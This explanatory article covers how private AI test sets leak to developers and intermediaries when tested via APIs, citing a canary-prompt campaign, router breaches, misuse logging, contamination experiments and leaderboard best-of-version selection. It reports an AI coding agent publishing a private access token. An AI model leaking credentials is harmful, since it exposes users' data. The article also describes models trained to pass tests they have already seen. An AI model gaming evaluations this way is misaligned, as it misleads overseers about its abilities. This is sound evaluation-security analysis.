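# Keeping private AI test sets private when testing through a developer's API

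## Private test sets and how testing exposes them

A private test set is an unpublished set of questions or tasks that measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or will refuse to do. Evaluators, meaning people or organizations outside the company that built the model, use these sets to check the company's claims and look for dangerous abilities. Each question or task, together with its answer or scoring rule, is called an item. A test may have a hundred items or a thousand, and the result is usually a single figure, such as the percentage of correct answers.

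Most of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers control. To test one, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer, which may then keep them, read them or use them to train its next model. If it trains on them, the next model's score will partly reflect prior exposure to the questions.

### Why evaluators keep items unpublished

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another and so shape the model's output. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights using a vast stock of examples. If those examples include a test item, the model can learn the answer without learning the skill being tested. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International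 AI Safety Report 2026* that contamination usually inflates scores. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the model to a student whose perfect mark means nothing because they peeked at the exam paper.

Published tests are especially prone to this because software that gathers training text from the web can gather the tests too. Inexact copies can cause the same problem. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that some multilingual tests are translations of English ones, so a model trained on the English original may recover the answer in another language.

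The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping test questions, answers or both private to lower the risk. The US standards institute NIST adopted this approach in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST will test models on quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, using data that developers cannot access.

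A private test item might start with a virologist writing half a page about a laboratory procedure in which a harmless virus failed to grow in cultured cells. The virologist lists what the technician did, asks which step caused the failure, and adds the correct answer and a scoring guide. Colleagues check the answer and the guide, and the item joins a private set on the evaluator's own drive. No web crawler can reach it there, and no model has processed it.

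### Why neither side wants to hand over its secret

If the model under test is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines, and the virologist's item can stay where it is. The developer of a closed model doesn't release the weights, so outsiders use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt to the model on the developer's computers and get an answer back.

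The evaluator's software sends the virologist's question to the developer in a prompt. The evaluator keeps the scoring guide, since it can mark the answer itself. The question has to arrive in a form the model can process, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) stress in *Double Blind Evals* that this means plain text, which the developer can read. Once the question is sent, the evaluator depends on how the developer handles it.

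The alternative is for the developer to send the weights to the evaluator. Developers have serious reasons to refuse. Trask and colleagues list the money invested in the weights, their value as intellectual property, and the potential for misuse of the model's capabilities. Anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for work that requires it, such as studying a model's internal activity. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test private.

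The evaluator has equally good reasons to keep its test set private. A private set is expensive to build, and its value depends on the developer not having seen it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from a nonprofit that builds privacy software, states that one side has to take the risk. In ordinary API testing, the evaluator takes it.

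Two developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee level" access, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Such access can help an evaluator learn far more about a model, but it does not in itself hide the test, because running private items on the developer's systems still puts them there.

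How much this matters depends on how far evaluators can rely on promises of confidentiality. Isaac and two colleagues, who work at Google, write that contracts and no-logging arrangements have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, reply in effect that such arrangements could still fail to stop an accidental leak into later training. The Trask group's argument rests on what could go wrong rather than on a documented breach, and several of its members build the technical alternative, an enclave whose encrypted memory the machine's operator cannot read. Still, even if the developer acts in good faith, an evaluator who sends a prompt through an ordinary API cannot see what happens to it afterwards.

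### What can happen to an exposed item

Exposure here means any event that puts private test items where the developer could log, read or train on them, whether or not it does. Contamination is one possible result, but several other things have to happen first.

First, the developer's system may store the virologist's question. Services commonly keep logs that can include the prompt, the model's answer and details such as the time of the request. Storage alone doesn't change any score, and an automatic process may delete the log after a month without anyone having used it. Under a contract for zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store the prompt or the answer after processing the request.

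A person, such as an engineer investigating a fault or a reviewer checking for misuse, may also read the question. Reading it does not train a model, but a staff member who remembers the question might write very similar practice material. A later model would then train on a close copy, even though the original never left the log.

A model may also be trained on the question without anyone having read it. A program that selects logged conversations in bulk for training can include the virologist's half page among millions of others. Rajore and colleagues note that even a developer that wants to leave test items out of its training data may have trouble recognising them. A test question about a failed cell culture, for example, looks much like one from any working biologist.

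A model does not learn from the questions in an ordinary test, because its weights stay fixed while it answers. Any contamination would affect later versions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of published research on closed models, gave an early warning that a model that was clean after its initial training may become contaminated through researchers' own testing. According to the review's totals, cited by Rajore and colleagues, some 42% of the papers it examined may have leaked data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). These totals cover samples that researchers sent under terms that did not rule out training, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how many of them any model trained on.

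Private test items can also reach a developer outside API testing. A developer may pay for the creation of a test, or own it outright, and receive the items under that arrangement, as OpenAI did when it commissioned problems for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. This can expose more than an API does. If a developer had commissioned the virologist's set, it might have a file containing the question, the correct answer and the scoring guide, all labelled as a test, before any model was tested on it.

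A question with its answer makes better training material than a question alone, so SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, withholds solutions and scoring information from developers, even for items it runs on their behalf. It also reports only overall statistics, which prevents a developer from identifying and working on the items its model failed. These measures make exposed items less useful but not harmless, because a developer can hire its own virologist to write the missing answers.

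### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In most tests, the worry is that exposure will make the developer's model look better than it is. Safety tests are more complicated because a high score may be a bad sign. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two kinds of biology test. One consists of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where more correct answers suggest a more dangerous model. The other has 297 openly dangerous questions that the model should refuse to answer.

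Suppose a model can answer 40 out of 100 questions about dangerous biology without having seen the answers. If its training data contained the answers to 30 of the other 60, it may score 70, and the evaluator will overstate the danger. If the developer instead trained the model to refuse 30 of the 40 questions it can answer, or to get them wrong, the score drops to 10. The model may still have the knowledge, and may reveal it when asked a new question on the same subject.

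*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) supports both halves of the example. Contamination can inflate a model's apparent capability when test items resemble its training data, while a lower score on WMDP, which researchers also use to check methods for removing hazardous knowledge, does not prove that the capability is gone. Overstating the danger may lead to needless restrictions on a useful model, while understating it may lead to the release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The second error could arise innocently, because a safety team that finds an alarming prompt in its logs has good reason to make the model refuse it. On a test where refusal is the right response, the same work raises the score, which again makes the model look safer.

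A model's refusal rate can change within weeks. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 542 biology prompts, ten times each. They wrote 398 of the prompts as requests that a model should refuse from the general public. On 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, they retested four leading closed models. The rate of correct refusal rose by 28 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

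Nothing here suggests that exposure caused the changes. Two of the models got worse, the shifts were spread broadly across subjects, and Gemini's improvement came with a switch to refusals issued by the API rather than the model. All four models also kept answering the harmless prompts almost exactly as before. But the episode shows that a developer can change a refusal score within weeks, and an evaluator could not tell from the score alone whether the developer had built a general safeguard or a patch for questions it had already seen. As a partial check, SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure the model's knowledge separately from its refusals.

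Test items can also be hazardous. A reader may learn something from a realistic question about a dangerous procedure, and a good deal more from its scoring guide. Evaluators therefore usually publish very little. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) keeps 107 items under restricted access and publishes only two paired examples. *WMDP* filtered out its most sensitive material before release, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) omits its prompt on evading screening. Marshall and colleagues concealed the name of one subject on which most of their 52 models had answered every prompt. This secrecy protects the public as well as the score, but it also means that an evaluator cannot simply publish the items afterwards to let others check the work.

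The evaluator also can't easily write more prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the *BioTIER* prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and win consensus approval. Few people have that knowledge. If the virologist's question turns up in a training set, rewording it may not help, because a model that has learned the answer can apply it to a similar question. Someone has to find a different laboratory failure that is as hard to diagnose and as safe to write down, and the reviewers have to start again.

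## Tracing where a test prompt goes after it is sent

The virologist's question may pass through several companies before any model processes it, and several systems may copy it along the way. On the shortest route, the evaluator's computer sends the question directly to the developer's API. Encryption hides the text only until it arrives there. The question then goes to a model server, the machine that runs the model, while other software checks it for misuse and may log it.

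On longer routes, a test prompt passes through other companies before it reaches the developer. Each company normally has to access the prompt's text to pass it on, so each could also keep a copy.

### Routers, resellers and cloud hosts

A router gives its customers one account and one API for many companies' models, which suits an evaluator who wants to compare dozens of them. The router OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). It sends each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. That company may be the model's developer, a host that runs open-weight models on its own machines, or a reseller that forwards the request again.

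A privacy setting such as zero data retention binds only the company that receives the request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Every company further along the chain can still see the whole prompt and answer. An OpenRouter customer can restrict a request to providers that qualify for zero data retention, and can separately exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Switching off training in the account settings does less, because it still allows providers that keep prompts without training on them.

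Large cloud companies also sell access to some closed models. An evaluator who buys access this way contracts with the cloud company and needs to ask it who runs the misuse checks, who holds the logs, and whether the developer can also see the prompts.

Evaluators usually send the same items to every model in a comparison, so a private set is only as private as the least secure route it takes. Good data-handling terms with three large developers can't protect an item that has also gone to a cheap host of an open-weight model. Evaluators who can't afford to run open-weight models in-house can at least limit how many companies receive the items. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning with unpublished puzzles, says in its *Official Testing Policy* that it uses another public provider for an open model only if the model's creator offers no API.

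### The canary campaign of 2026

Until recently, evaluators had little evidence of what happens to prompts on these routes. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, gathered some between July and November 2026 by sending about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-data-retention settings were ignored.

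The fake secrets, known as canaries, included web links and keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every attempt to use a key. Each secret existed in only one place, so if anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew that a person or program had read the prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

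Moore's team also mapped the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. The team sent slightly broken requests as well. Each router wrapped the error message from the company behind it in its own message, so the layers showed the chain of systems the request had passed through. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

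One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Apart from secrecy, this matters to an evaluator because the model would be answering a prompt the evaluator did not write, which might change the score.

Attackers had been stealing data from inside three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short windows in late October. The attacker took every request, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. If so, as KBY Technologies observes, a customer's retention setting could not have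 protected the text, because the theft happened before the provider would apply the setting. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace for model access sends each request to the cheapest seller, and sellers there offered low prices and logged the traffic they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually attempted to log in. A separate routing service had been forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them. It has since told Dragos that it stopped.

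Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Prompts sent to US companies that host and resell the lab's models set off the same link-fetching.

Somebody posted a secret link from one of Dragos's prompts in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. The person may have been looking into Dragos's complaint, but the copy still existed more than three weeks after the request, and people could share its contents.

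OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model). Researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It reported no breach of its own systems and said it had notified all customers who might be affected.

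OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Cornelißen notes in *Dragos* (2026) that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether these are the same three companies that Dragos found breached. The removal shows up in traffic figures for Phala, which received some 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in the month to 11 November and none afterwards.

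Three companies have publicly confirmed incidents, and Cornelißen sets out what went wrong at each:

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token for a private store, and outsiders downloaded samples of prompts | Requests to three open-weight models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
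| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests for models by the Chinese developer MiniMax on to MiniMax's own API | Novita gave no dates |

The campaign provides the documented breaches missing from Trask and colleagues' argument, but all of them occurred at hosts and resellers. Nothing in the campaign shows that attackers got into OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or that any company trained on the planted prompts. The thieves wanted cloud credentials. A question about cell culture would have been of little use to them, but they would have copied it with everything else.

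The campaign also does not show that the leading developers kept test prompts private. A canary sends an alert only when somebody uses it. If a company stored a prompt, showed it to a reviewer and trained a model on it, but never opened the link or tried the key, Dragos would have seen nothing.

Dragos advises customers to choose the provider themselves, to check that privacy settings change where requests go, and to avoid reseller marketplaces. It says that going directly to the company that runs the model carries the least exposure, but warns that data can still leak through a breach there or through data-sharing agreements.

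### Leaks through search and other tools

A model that can use tools may send parts of an item to companies the evaluator didn't plan to share it with. Suppose the evaluator lets the model search the web while it works on the virologist's question. The search company receives the model's query, which may repeat a distinctive sentence from the item. If the model opens some of the results, the owners of those websites can see the visits, and the addresses it requests may also contain search terms. A contract with the developer doesn't bind the search company or the website owners.

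ARC Prize keeps web search off because a search could leak its unpublished puzzles to the web. It also leaves other added tools, such as code execution, off by default and declares any exception in its published test settings.

Links inside an item create a similar problem. A programming task might link to a private code repository, or a biology task to a data file. During the Dragos campaign, a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private repositories named in prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to the Chinese lab's models. The Hacker News also reports that one large US provider, which Dragos did not name, was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. So turning search on for one run may leave an item's links in a system that keeps visiting them long after the test ends.

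Some tests do need the web because they measure browsing skill. For these, the evaluator can save copies of the relevant pages and serve them from its own machines, with no outside connection. This makes the test less realistic, but the model's queries stay with the evaluator.

The evaluator's own tools can also leak test items. Many answers are too long or too varied for a simple program to mark, so an evaluator may use a second model to mark them. If that model also runs behind an API, its developer receives the question, a labelled attempt at an answer and the scoring guide, which the evaluator had withheld from the developer under test. A coding assistant can cause a similar leak if an engineer opens it in a folder that contains the items.

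### Misuse checks and flagged prompts

Developers use misuse classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. A high score may lead the system to block the answer, warn or suspend the account, or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

Items that test dangerous capabilities are the most likely to trigger these classifiers, because a good item resembles a request from someone planning harm. Repeating the items makes the pattern more noticeable. Including repeated runs, *BioTIER* sent each model 3,980 requests that a classifier might reasonably flag.

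A prompt flagged as suspected misuse can fall outside the storage terms the evaluator was relying on. A contract may let the developer keep flagged prompts longer than ordinary ones and may let staff read them. Even a zero data retention agreement may contain such an exception. The evaluator therefore has to check for exceptions as well as the standard retention period, and should ask whether they cover the whole exchange or only a record that something was flagged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write their own terms and can revise them, so a careful evaluator saves a dated copy of the terms that applied on the day of the run.

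A security system can unintentionally bypass a retention setting. In a notice on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitor had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the affected requests included some marked for zero data retention. MiniMax deleted the stored links and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed. Apart from the visits themselves, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. If the company's account of its own logs is right, the monitor kept only links and internet addresses, which would reveal little about most test items. But a misuse monitor that stored whole prompts could bypass the ordinary storage limit in the same way.

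An evaluator can warn the developer before running dangerous items, so that the classifiers don't suspend the account halfway through. SecureBio's request for model versions without safety filters depends on this kind of cooperation. But the developer then knows which account is running a test, and roughly when, so anyone who wanted the items would know where to look. Without a warning, the items may blend in with other customers' traffic until the classifiers flag them and send them to a reviewer. Both choices are risky for the most hazardous items, and the evaluator may do better to agree with the developer in writing on who will review the flags.

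### Logs and training data

A company that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. Together AI, an American company that hosts open-weight models, kept samples of its customers' prompts in a private store on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. An AI coding agent working on a public project included the store's access token in what it published. Outsiders used the token to download the samples and search them for credentials. *Security event* (2026), the notice Together AI published in November, describes the leaked material as a subset of prompts from June and July. An evaluator whose test items were among them would have gone about four months without knowing. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

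Training terms depend on the kind of account. OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, while users of personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, as Axios reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. A test question can easily end up under the personal terms. The virologist might paste the question into a personal ChatGPT account to see whether it is hard enough, weeks before the evaluator runs the official test on business terms. If the virologist has not opted out, OpenAI may train on the question. An evaluator should ask the people who write and review its items whether they have pasted any into a personal account.

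Some companies reserve the right to use de-identified data, from which they have removed names, account details and other identifying information. This protects the customer's identity but does very little to keep a test item private. The virologist's half page about a failed cell culture names nobody, so it could pass through de-identification unchanged. Privacy law can also leave test items unprotected. For example, China's rules for generative AI services forbid providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, and apply only to services offered to the public within mainland China. They don't cover a foreign evaluator's test item, because it doesn't identify a user and isn't sent through a service offered to the public there.

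De-identification also makes it harder to trace test items later. Once the developer has cut the link between a conversation and an account, it can't simply look up the evaluator's account and list the items that went into training. OpenAI had this kind of difficulty in September 2026, in a dispute over mathematics.

### What OpenAI could say about its own data

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. The model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time in three dimensions. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related work. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily, and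 reached their own breakthrough on 15 August.

Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer.

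OpenAI says it began the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had resolved two of the prize problems. It set its new model to work on all those still open, and the agents reached their Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after the first one started. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was made public, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly, as do the exact results for the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

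OpenAI then said "we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this unlikely. It later said that recent prompts could not have had any influence.

These statements concern two separate issues, access and training. A company with good access records can check whether staff or agents opened a particular customer's files. To know whether the same text contributed to training, it would have to follow the text through de-identification, selection and any rewriting into new training examples. OpenAI was confident about access and much less so about training. Its later statement may be right, since a model cannot learn from prompts that arrive after its training data is fixed. But that doesn't settle the matter, because the pair had been working for almost a year and had sent earlier drafts too. Much would also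 depend on the kind of account they used and whether they had opted out.

None of this shows that OpenAI's model learned anything from the two mathematicians. The differences between the proofs are evidence against it, and a rumour that a problem has been solved may be enough to make a company spend heavily on solving it too. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its model and gave little thought to how it would look. He also complains that nobody outside these companies knows what it means for data to be "used to improve model performance", which is also the evaluator's problem.

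The dispute concerned research notes, whose influence on a model is hard to establish because it could be faint, and because two groups working on the same equations may arrive at similar ideas independently. A developer could more easily give a definite answer about a test item, at least for exact copies, by searching its training data for the item's fixed wording. But the evaluator might have to show the developer the item to request that search. An evaluator who is told "nobody accessed your data" should therefore ask separately about training, and ask before the test, while the developer can still keep the items out of its training data.

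### Questions to answer before sending anything

If the evaluator can't find out whether a company on the route keeps a copy of the prompt, it is safest to assume the company does.

- Which companies will receive the prompt, and in what order? Can any of them forward it elsewhere when a server is busy or fails?
- Whose terms apply, the developer's or a cloud company's, and are they the terms for a business account?
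- How long does each company store prompts and answers? Does that limit also cover security logs, debugging samples and backups?
- What happens to a flagged prompt: how long does the company keep it, and who may read it?
- Can anyone use the text for training, including de-identified copies or new examples based on it?
- Can the model search the web, run code with an internet connection or open links inside an item?
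- Will any other AI service see the items or the scoring guide, such as a model that marks the answers or an engineer's coding assistant?
- Has anyone already tried an item in a personal account?

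## Estimating how much exposure changes a score

If a developer trains its next model on an evaluator's items, the damage depends on how many items the model learns and how much better it does on them. A simple formula combines the two:

observed score = (1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*

Here *f* is the share of items the model has learned, *p* is the success rate it would have had without exposure, and *q* is its success rate on the learned items. The formula assumes that the learned items were no easier than the others to begin with.

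Suppose a new model would get 25% (*p*) of a hard test right without exposure, but it has learned half the items (*f*) and gets 60% (*q*) of those right. The unlearned half adds 12.5 points to its score and the learned half adds 30, for a total of 42.5%. Exposure has raised the score by *f*(*q* − *p*), or 17.5 points.

The value of *q* may be well below 100%, because the model may have seen a question without its answer or remember it only in part. A strong model also has less to gain. If it would get 90% right anyway, perfect recall of half the items adds only 5 points. If the developer has trained the model to refuse the exposed items, *q* is lower than *p*.

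For a model with a true success rate of 25%, the formula gives these scores:

| Share of items learned | Score if it gets 60% of them right | Score if it gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 32.5% |
| 25% | 33.8% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

A small leak is hard to detect from a score. On a 100-item test, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which is roughly how much it would typically vary if the evaluator had written a different 100 items of the same kind. If the model has learned ten of the items and now answers 60% of those correctly instead of 25%, its score rises by only 3.5 points.

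The evaluator also can't determine *f* and *q* separately from the score. A model that has learned a quarter of the items and gets 95% of those right scores 42.5% too, and a better model with no exposure could get the same score. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs results on items the developer has never received.

An ordinary API run sends every item, so *f* could reach 100%. The actual value depends on how easily a model learns items in its training data.

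### How much repetition it takes to memorise a test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated models to measure the effect. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch on web text plus copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, far fewer than commercial models.

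With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. A private test that entered a commercial model's training data once would make up a far smaller share.

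The models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. But these models were too small to solve the problems without having seen them, so *p* was close to zero. A large model might combine a partial memory of an item with real ability, and the experiment can't show how much that would add to its score.

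The team also measured how well each model predicted the reference solutions, token by token. With just one copy of the test in their training data, almost all the models predicted the solutions better than the team estimated they could after any amount of training on clean text. That estimate extends a fitted curve to unlimited computing power, so the exact comparison is unreliable. Still, a model can apparently learn something from a test before its score changes.

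Several things weakened the effect:

- **More fresh text.** Training for longer on new material diluted the copies.
- **Fine-tuning on similar problems.** MATH comes with a separate set of practice problems. Further training on these made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. It helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies.
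- **A higher temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores about fortyfold for models that had seen 1,000 copies, down to the level of uncontaminated models. It also roughly halved scores for models that had seen ten copies or fewer, so it is not a free correction.
- **Longer solutions.** A model reciting from memory can go wrong at every token. If it had a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Heavily contaminated models did better than this at low temperature, because they became more certain as the solution went on.

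The virologist's item gets little protection from length, since the answer is a single step in a procedure. A multiple-choice item gets even less.

Ten copies are not necessarily safe. An evaluator who runs each item ten times, as the *BioTIER* team did, may put ten copies in the developer's logs, and testing several of the developer's models multiplies that number. A developer might also use logged conversations in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less data, so each item would make up a larger share.

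Other differences make API logs less harmful than the experiment's copies. The copies of MATH included correct solutions, whereas a log holds the question and the tested model's answer, which is often wrong on a hard test. Many developers also remove duplicates before training. The experiment therefore shows that repeated training on questions and their solutions can produce a very high score, but it gives no reliable threshold for a commercial model trained only on the questions.

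### Gaining from many attempts

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, even if it never reads or trains on any test item.

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%. On a 100-item test, the standard error of each score is 5 points. If luck affects each version independently, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 60%, two standard errors above the true rate. The developer can then report a 10-point improvement even though no version is better than the others.

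The real effect is smaller because all 27 versions answer the same items. Much of the luck in a score comes from which items the evaluator happened to write, and that luck raises or lowers every version's score together. If all the versions get the same 40 items right and the same 40 wrong, and luck decides only the other 20, the best version would score about 54% or 55%.

Neither hiding the items nor reporting only overall statistics, as SecureBio does, prevents this, because the developer needs only the total score to choose the highest-scoring version. An evaluator can limit the number of versions it will test, publish every result, or test the chosen version again on new items.

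### The Leaderboard Illusion

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time, and one with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

Arena has no fixed set of private items because its users write new prompts every day. But it sends each prompt to the models through APIs, so developers receive its test questions just as they receive an evaluator's.

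In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. From January to March 2025 they also collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves, asking the unnamed models who had built them. They found 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer.

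Developers could see their private versions' scores and did not have to publish them. Trask and colleagues write that the developer of the 27 versions published the top scorer, but Singh and colleagues could not confirm this because they had no access to the private scores. However, the version Meta entered publicly was clearly unusual. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version.

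Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could raise its score by choosing the best of several versions. They reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points from ten in a summary box. They also tested this on the site, where two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

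The team's other main finding was that some developers received far more of Arena's prompts than others. A developer that serves its own model through an API receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's machines could request only 20% of the data involving it. Arena also showed some models to users far more often than others, and private versions brought in still more prompts. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%.

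Arena prompts help a developer prepare for later ones because users often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. This calculation was possible because Cohere had kept 567,319 prompts that Arena sent to its API. So at least one developer has stored and analysed an evaluator's prompts in bulk, though it did so openly and Arena's prompts were not secret in the way a private test set is.

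To measure how much such data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. The researchers tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
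|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. The team tested whether training on one sample of users' prompts would help on another, and it did, whereas in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment the benefit disappeared when the problems changed. If an evaluator replaces exposed items with new ones in the same style, a developer that studied the old items would keep some of its advantage if studying them had made its model better at that style of question.

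### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also promised to state the rule explicitly in future, which suggests that the policy could have been clearer.

Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between the two scores still benefits from the noise. Arena also put open models' share of the data at 40.9% and accused the paper of leaving out open-weight models. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to count as open.

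They disagree more substantially about the gain from choosing the best version. Arena calculated a gain of only about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. For identical versions, Singh and colleagues' formula gives about 18 points. That formula uses an upper limit for the best of 50 results. Using the expected value instead gives about 14 points, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are close.

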